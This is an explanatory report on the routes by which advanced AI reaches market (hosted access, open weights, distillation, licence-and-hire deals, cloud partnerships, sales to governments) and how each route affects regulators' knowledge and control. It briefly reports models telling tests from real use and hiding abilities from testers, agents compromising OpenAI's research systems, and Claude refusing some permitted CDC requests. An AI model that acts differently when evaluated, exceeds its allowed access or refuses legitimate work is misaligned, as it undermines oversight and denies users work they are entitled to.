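# Routes to market for advanced AI and the uncertainty they create for regulation

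## What regulators do not know, and why the route to market matters

A commercialisation route is the way an artificial intelligence (AI) system comes into use, whether by its developer or by others. After training a model, a company can rent it out, publish it, sell it or keep it. The choice affects how much outsiders can learn about the model and how much anyone can still do if it proves dangerous. Governments have to write rules for these routes without knowing how capable the next models will be or which route their developers will take.

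Suppose a company develops a model that is good at finding faults in software and rents it out. Customers send requests over the internet while the model stays on the company's computers. If criminals start using it to break into hospitals, a regulator can order the company to close accounts, block certain requests or switch the model off. If the company instead publishes the model for anyone to download, researchers can study it and software firms can use it to repair their own products, but the same order would achieve little because copies would be on machines that the company cannot control or find. The company could also keep the model to itself and use it for its own research. Outsiders could not then misuse the model unless they stole it, but they also could not report its faults, and the regulator might not know that it exists.

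### The routes and the basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so an unchanged model can leave the category when more capable ones appear. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. The wording matters in law because, as the review notes, courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what engineers have in mind.

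Most such models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

With hosted access, the model stays on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to successively larger groups of users, with time to observe between steps. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In internal use, or internal deployment, only the company that developed the model uses it. A government buying a model may rent access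 or run a copy of the weights on its own machines. Rivals can also acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs.

One model may take several of these routes in turn. The trajectory of AI is its path over years: how capable it becomes, how fast, who holds it and how widely people use it. A legal trigger is an event, such as a sale or the crossing of a computing threshold, that makes a legal duty apply. If the trigger is a sale, the duty does not apply to a model that its developer never sells.

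### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers 100,000 drivers does not know who will crash next year, but past claims show roughly how many will. This is risk in the narrow sense, where the possible outcomes are known and each has a probability. If the same insurer tried to price the harm from publishing the fault-finding model, its experts could not agree on how attackers and defenders would respond to each other. They would have no series of comparable releases for estimating probabilities, and they would disagree about how to weigh a gain for researchers against a breach at a hospital.

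These three disagreements match the definition of deep uncertainty in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The definition applies when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the analysis of frontier AI risk, goes further and argues that nobody has thought of some relevant events. Analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they have not thought of, however much data they have.

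AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known in advance. This is persuasive for rules that require a safeguard against a particular harm, but less so for a limit on how many people hold a model. Such a limit can reduce harms that nobody has yet described, though it also holds back unforeseen benefits.

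### Five things a regulator may not know

The most basic gap in regulators' knowledge is what a system can do. A model's average error in training falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data and computing power. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that one cannot predict from this curve which practical abilities a model will gain as its error falls. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of them, while earlier models had solved 2 percent.

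Tests before release narrow this gap but do not close it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": performance on such tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Abilities can also grow after training, because some models give better answers when they use more computing power per answer. Learning in the lab, which means discovering harms by testing before or without deployment, therefore misses some harms. People find the rest through learning from use, which means discovering harms only because the system is deployed.

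A regulator who knew everything a model could do would still not know who will use it or for what. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that general capabilities are especially hard to judge in advance because so much depends on how people respond to them. Its example is the smartphone's effect on driving safety, which no one could have determined by inspecting the phone alone. The host of a rented model can at least keep records of requests, but someone who runs a downloaded copy at home need not report to anyone.

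The third unknown is how soon successor models will arrive, which determines how long findings about the present model stay useful. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. They present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In February 2026 they called all four plausible and found little expert consensus on which was most likely. The gains made in 2026 are evidence against a stall, but the pace of future progress remains uncertain. In one pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would be compressed into two. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among skilled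 generalists.

Regulators also do not know how many actors will hold a given capability. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million, which keeps the number of developers small. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. If computing prices stayed the same, matching a $500 million model two years later would cost between about $125 million (500 ÷ 2²) and $14 million (500 ÷ 6²). This wide range makes it hard to predict how many developers could afford to do so. The estimate also covers only developers who train from scratch, and an open-weight release or successful distillation would give others the capability much sooner.

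The last consideration is reversibility, which is how far people can reverse a release, or society's reliance on it, after they find harm. No one can recall published weights, as Bengio and colleagues note. The operator of a hosted model can switch it off, but a hospital or bank that has built its work around the model may find the withdrawal worse than the fault. Whatever the route to market, withdrawing a model cannot undo some kinds of damage, such as the theft of records.

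Reducing one of these unknowns can increase another. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many independent researchers can examine what the model can do, but the developer gives up control over who has it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in general terms in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. A technology's effects are hard to see early on because most of them appear only after people have built products with it and adjusted their lives to those products. By then, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it. Collingridge studied the car as one example. When a scientist traced the smog of Los Angeles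 to car exhaust in the 1950s, millions of people already drove to work.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom read the rest of Collingridge's work. They revive his idea of "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. In nuclear power, high-rise building systems and the US space shuttle, Collingridge found features that raise this cost: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Using many small units instead keeps options open.

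These criteria rank the routes to market differently. Hosted frontier models run in large, expensive data centres, the kind of system Collingridge distrusted, yet the operator can correct or withdraw a model. Open-weight models spread the technology among many small operators, as Collingridge would have preferred, but the developer cannot fix a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded.

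For AI, several writers think the early half of the dilemma deserves more weight than it usually gets. Kolt and colleagues compare it with a pandemic, in which border closures work best when the evidence is thinnest and do little once the disease has spread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" pairs this danger with a second one, that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work. Laws, too, become harder to change once people depend on them and defend them.

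### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, credits the best account of it to Larry Downes, who argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Procedure is part of the cause. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, writes that US agencies must support each new rule with layers of analysis and review and prepare to defend it in court. As a result, rules take years to write and agencies avoid reopening them, which legal scholars call ossification.

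For example, US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to LawAI, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still lost much of their effectiveness.

Dickinson's own example is the opposite case, a law that came to cover too much. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target people who broke into sensitive computer systems. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine on the internet, and some courts then read it as covering employees who violated an employer's computer policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow that reading until 2021, 35 years after the Act passed.

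Thierer treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, with greater stress on its social causes. But either problem can occur without the other. Early in a technology's life, even a legislature that could pass any law in an afternoon would not know what the law should contain. And the export rules fell behind even though everyone in the industry expected computers to get faster.

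Neither idea holds in every case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the strongest version of the dilemma, that adequate control is impossible, against several decades of experience and finds it false. Some technologies were new but did harm through familiar means, such as a known pollutant, so regulators did not have to wait for surprises. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the rare disasters were hard to calculate in advance, but regulators could still build in several layers of protection because the dangerous equipment sat in a limited number of places, competent organisations ran it and hardly anyone opposed strict control. The article concludes that the tension between knowledge and control varies in strength from case to case. The pacing problem varies too, since, as Bennett Moses (2007) notes in *Recurring Dilemmas*, not every technology gives rise to litigation or legal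 scholarship.

That is a good answer to fatalism, but it offers only limited comfort about AI, which the same article lists among the diffuse, weakly defined technologies that have proved hardest to manage. A frontier model on the servers of a few companies shares one advantage with aviation, the small number of operators, but lacks the long experience with stable designs and the broad agreement that strict control is necessary. Open-weight release removes that one advantage too.

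### Three questions to ask of every route

If knowledge and control vary from case to case, a regulator can ask how each route changes them.

The route to market affects who learns about an AI model and its use, and how soon. Hosted access can produce a record of real use, but the record belongs to the host, and a government may see only what the host chooses or is required to share. With open weights, independent researchers can inspect the model itself, but most of what users do with it stays hidden. Internal use leaves nearly all the knowledge with the developer.

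A company may be able to cut off access to an AI system while copies remain and people still rely on it, so regulators need to ask separately whether access, copies and reliance can be withdrawn. Economists have formally modelled how quickly to deploy a technology when people learn from its use but mistakes may be permanent, and several proposals for regulation start from the same tension.

The route to market can affect the pace of research. Revenue from customers can pay for the next training run, and rivals and universities can build on published weights that they could not afford to produce themselves. A model kept in-house earns nothing, but it may also speed up research if it helps to design its successor. Outsiders would then have the least information when progress was fastest.

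## How AI technology passes from one organisation to another

An organisation can acquire AI technology from another by reading its research, hiring its engineers, obtaining a model's weights or outputs, or gaining the right to resell a model. A research paper explains a method, but its readers still need data, computing power and engineers to use it. An engineer who changes employer also brings knowledge that papers leave out, such as which training runs failed. Weights give the recipient a finished model, while outputs provide only material for training another one. A resale right lets a cloud company sell access to a model that someone else developed.

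The career of the engineer Noam Shazeer includes several of these transfers. In 2017 Shazeer and seven colleagues at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Anyone could use the idea, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Shazeer left Google in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In 2024 Google paid for a licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer.

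### From universities to companies

In the classic form of technology transfer, a university patents an invention and licenses it to a company. Stanford, for instance, owned the patent on the PageRank search method and licensed it to Google in return for shares. In AI, most knowledge has left universities through papers and hiring instead. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. They published the method, which let rivals copy it, and formed a company with no products. Google bought the company the next year to employ them.

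Companies have since taken over building leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 percent), universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. OpenAI alone released 19. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or frequent citation, so the figures describe prominent models and not the whole field. Cost is probably the main reason for the shift, since few universities could pay for a frontier training run.

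Outsiders can still contribute ideas that are cheap to test. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because the institute selected its training data carefully.

Less knowledge now flows back from companies. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open-source training code as with no training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

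Anyone, including a regulator, can read a published paper, and no one can withdraw it. Publication helps regulators understand what AI systems can do, but it also lets more organisations build them and speeds up the development of their successors. Corporate secrecy slows this spread but leaves regulators with less information. When a researcher changes jobs, outsiders can see the move but not the knowledge the researcher takes to the new employer. A former employer can sue over stolen trade secrets, but California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a rival.

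### Deals that license technology and hire staff

In the United States, the parties to a large company purchase must notify the competition authorities, which can investigate before the deal closes. A large company can get much of the same result through a licence-and-hire deal, in which it pays to license a start-up's technology and offers jobs to its founders and many of its researchers. The start-up uses the fee to repay its investors and continues with its remaining staff. Because no one buys the start-up, the parties may not have to notify the authorities.

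In March 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff of about 70. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for the licence. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, for a reported $2.7 billion. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of Windsurf. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, for a reported $20 billion.

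The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business. It then cleared the deal because it considered Inflection a weak competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but could not review it. Seven member states had asked it to step in, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that states cannot refer deals that fall outside their own merger laws. Germany's competition authority agreed that such deals can be mergers but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the deal to fall under German merger control. In the United States, the press reported inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission into Microsoft's deal and by the Department of Justice into Google's deal with Character.AI.

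Merger law can in principle cover deals in which a large company hires a start-up's researchers and licenses its technology. But many merger rules apply only above a certain level of sales, and an AI start-up may have valuable researchers and hardly any sales. If the parties don't have to notify an authority, the authority may first learn of the deal from the news. By then it could cancel the licence, but it could not order the researchers to return to their old employer, so the deal is hard to reverse. These deals also tend to leave fewer independent developers, which makes it easier to know who holds the most advanced abilities, although the start-up may still license its technology to others if the large company's licence is not exclusive.

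### Cloud partnerships

Developers need computing power long before revenue from customers can cover it. In a typical cloud partnership, a cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer agrees to buy much of its computing from the investor. The investor usually also gains the right to sell the developer's models to its own cloud customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in two stages, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division its primary cloud and training partner. Google has also invested in Anthropic.

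Part of the money returns to the investor. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it in the investor's data centres, the investor records $3 billion in revenue and still owns its stake. Grogan argues that this loop rewarded high spending and inflated the value of AI companies. By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using its own valuation models rather than a market price. The loop is weaker evidence of inflated values than Grogan suggests, because Amazon did not set Anthropic's valuation alone. Other investors led the funding rounds that raised it from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026.

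A partnership can transfer technology and information as well as money and computing power. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and had rights to use its models and products until 2032. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships can give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that rivals lack, and can make it costly for developers to switch provider. The CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and concluded that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

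The companies in a partnership know its terms and how much computing it involves, while outsiders depend on company announcements and financial filings. Either company can end the partnership within the limits of the contract, and a regulator can address an order to either one. Partnerships concentrate frontier models in a few data centres, which makes it easier to count who holds them. But they can make it harder to know who uses a model and for what, because a developer may see little of what happens on its partner's platform.

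### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions or tasks to a stronger model, the "teacher", and trains its own model, the "student", to give similar answers. The teacher's weights never leave its owner's computers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that the technique is neither new nor illegal in itself. The dispute is about developers who distil a rival's model without permission.

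In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on the outputs of its Claude models. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, and that industry partners confirmed some of the findings.

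This is evidence of who asked the questions, but it doesn't show how much the answers improved the rivals' models. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or 0.16 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. Distillation on that scale could not have replaced ordinary training data, but it could have helped a good deal in the later stages of training, when developers use far fewer examples to teach skills such as coding.

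The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and US officials said the company had copied American models. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, issued an advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named six companies and alleged that these had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

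OpenAI then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI said that the campaign began on 1 July, intensified later that month and ended by 28 July. It involved no break-in to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group, but it believed that a core group had links to Moonshot. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so answers collected on the busiest days, 24 and 25 July, came too late for that release but could have gone into a later version.

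China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had accused US developers of training on Chinese models' outputs. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory.

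The technique is common, as the ministry says, but that does not refute the allegation that companies used false accounts to evade a rival's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have a commercial interest in accusing cheaper competitors of copying them, and outsiders cannot check most of their evidence.

The host of the teacher model can see a rival's requests, but it has to pick them out from ordinary traffic, and only the rival knows whether it trained on the answers. The host can close accounts, although Anthropic found that new ones soon replaced them. It cannot take back answers the rival has already collected. Distillation therefore makes it harder to know how many organisations will have an ability and how soon. It also makes a rival's progress harder to interpret. If a Chinese developer caught up mainly by distillation, its progress might slow once access ended, whereas a developer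 that relied on its own research could keep going. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, which is plausible because whoever trains the student model decides which safeguards to include.

### Sales to governments

Governments mostly obtain frontier AI by buying access under contracts that specify how they may use it. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over such a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains most of the undisputed facts.

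US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

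In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that elected governments, not their suppliers, decide how to use lawful military tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, arguing that a military cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of an essential system reserves control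 over lawful uses. This argument has some force, because models do refuse requests. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. The government based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

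In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found it hard to reconcile a fear of sabotage with the Pentagon's continued contract negotiations after the designation.

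The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic trains Claude and could change it through updates, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear changes that would stop the model from performing military tasks. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that this statute did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

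That reasoning is too broad, because every developer trains its models and can alter the next version, so the same fear could justify designating almost any AI supplier. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

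For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the survival of just one of the government's two designations was enough to put contractors at risk. A contractor that has built Claude into its products may have to replace it or breach its contract.

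In a sale of this kind, the government knows how it uses the model but the seller and the public know very little, which adds to the uncertainty about use. Even the two disputed restrictions became widely known only because the parties fell out. A seller can decline to renew a contract or supply a new version, and a government can cancel, but these steps take time once an agency depends on the model. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

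## How sales and investment change the pace of research

AI developers earn money from licences, resale deals and government contracts, and they spend much of it on building their next models. Investors may also pay for that research if they expect large sales later.

### The loop from revenue to research

When a company sells access to a useful AI model, the revenue and the prospect of more attract investors and lenders. The company spends its revenue and the new funding on computing power and staff to train a more capable model, which it can then sell. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop". CFG, a European think tank, adds that new infrastructure lowers costs, which speeds up development further.

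Anthropic has gone through this loop very quickly. Its revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it released its programming tool Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Lenders provided money before most of that revenue arrived. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. To supply the chips, a specially created company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI processors and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments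 to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips, and the chip designer Broadcom, which profits from the sale, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest protected portion but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection.

Most of the money goes into computers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its staff grew by about 170 percent in a year, to about 5,300, while its revenue grew by about 1,200 percent. About a quarter of its computing power serves paying customers, and the rest goes to research and training, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026).

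OpenAI depends more on outside capital. The Information reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* that the company's revenue reached $10 billion that quarter. But it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs.

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) estimates that industry-wide AI revenue reached an annualised $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the figure a year earlier. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter, more than double the total a year before. Over the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending equalled 2.3 percent of US gross domestic product. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost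 all for computing.

The route to market affects who gets this money. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes it harder to charge for access, but they also have fewer advanced chips and a different home market.

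### How one assumption changes the outcome

Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing, and starts at $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares two assumptions about its sales.

| Year | Spending if revenue triples each year | Spending if revenue grows 1.5 times each year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | $40 billion | 1 |
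| 1 | $120 billion | $60 billion | 2 |
| 2 | $360 billion | $90 billion | 4 |
| 3 | $1,080 billion | $135 billion | 8 |
| 4 | $3,240 billion | $203 billion | 16 |

Spending that triples every year grows 81-fold in four years (3⁴), while spending that grows by 50% a year grows about fivefold (1.5⁴). The ratio between the two doubles every year, so a regulator who is unsure which growth rate will hold is unsure by a factor of 16 about the resources behind models four years from now.

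Tripling for four years looks very hard to sustain from today's level. Analysts expect the five big technology companies to spend a combined total of well over $1 trillion in 2027, so a single developer spending $3.2 trillion would need an economy organised largely around AI. You and Bye calculate that if revenue at the leading companies kept tripling, it would approach the size of the current world economy in about six years. They do not forecast this, but conclude that within that time either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

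The fixed share is a simplification too. Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 251 percent of its sales in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its sales rose about 30-fold over that period, while its computing bill rose about sixfold, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion a quarter. Borrowing can instead let spending grow faster than sales.

The amount of computing a dollar buys also changes. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (Dwarkesh, 2026) reported in the summer that short-term rental prices for chips had risen more than 40 percent since February, and that large developers were paying even more. If prices doubled, an 81-fold rise in spending would buy only about 40 times as much computing.

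### Why capability need not rise in proportion

More computing power brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing adds the same number of points to a model's test score, a company that grows its computing 81-fold (6.3 doublings) gains only 2.7 times as many points as one that grows it fivefold (2.3 doublings), despite having 16 times the resources. A few points can still matter a great deal if they turn a model that usually fails at a task into one that usually succeeds.

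Money also speeds up some steps of research more than others. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave this as a reason not to equate more code and more experiments with faster progress. The tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink.

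Selling a model can take resources away from research, because chips being used to answer customers' requests cannot train a new model at the same time. Dwarkesh estimates that serving models took about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and takes around half or more now.

Some recent growth also came from resources that developers could draw on only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that chip factories were already making tens of millions of graphics processors a year, which manufacturers could adapt for AI, and that vast amounts of digital text existed. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Developers have now used up this slack and have to wait for new factories, power stations and data.

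### AI that does AI research

The loop would run faster if models did more of the research themselves. OpenAI publishes data on its progress towards this with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reported that agents did better at analysis (58 percent) than at building research infrastructure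 (43 percent).

OpenAI's researchers value these systems. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top 10 percent used at least $23,000. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its members, to keep the agents for three months.

So far, the pace of progress has increased less than the amount of work agents do. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the work of OpenAI's agents rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day. It also reports that, on OpenAI's version of an index that combines many tests, the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading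 models since late 2024. That is about 17 percent faster. The two rates cover different periods, and work that agents did in October may not show up in models until 2027, so this comparison probably understates the agents' eventual effect. But staff told OpenAI that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher who works on the early stage of training credited an agent with important ideas.

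The success rates call for some caution because OpenAI used an AI system to judge many of the outcomes, and its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. In the data it published in September, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Oversight can also slow research. In July, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks.

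### The falling price of a given capability

Once a capability exists, the price of using it drops quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

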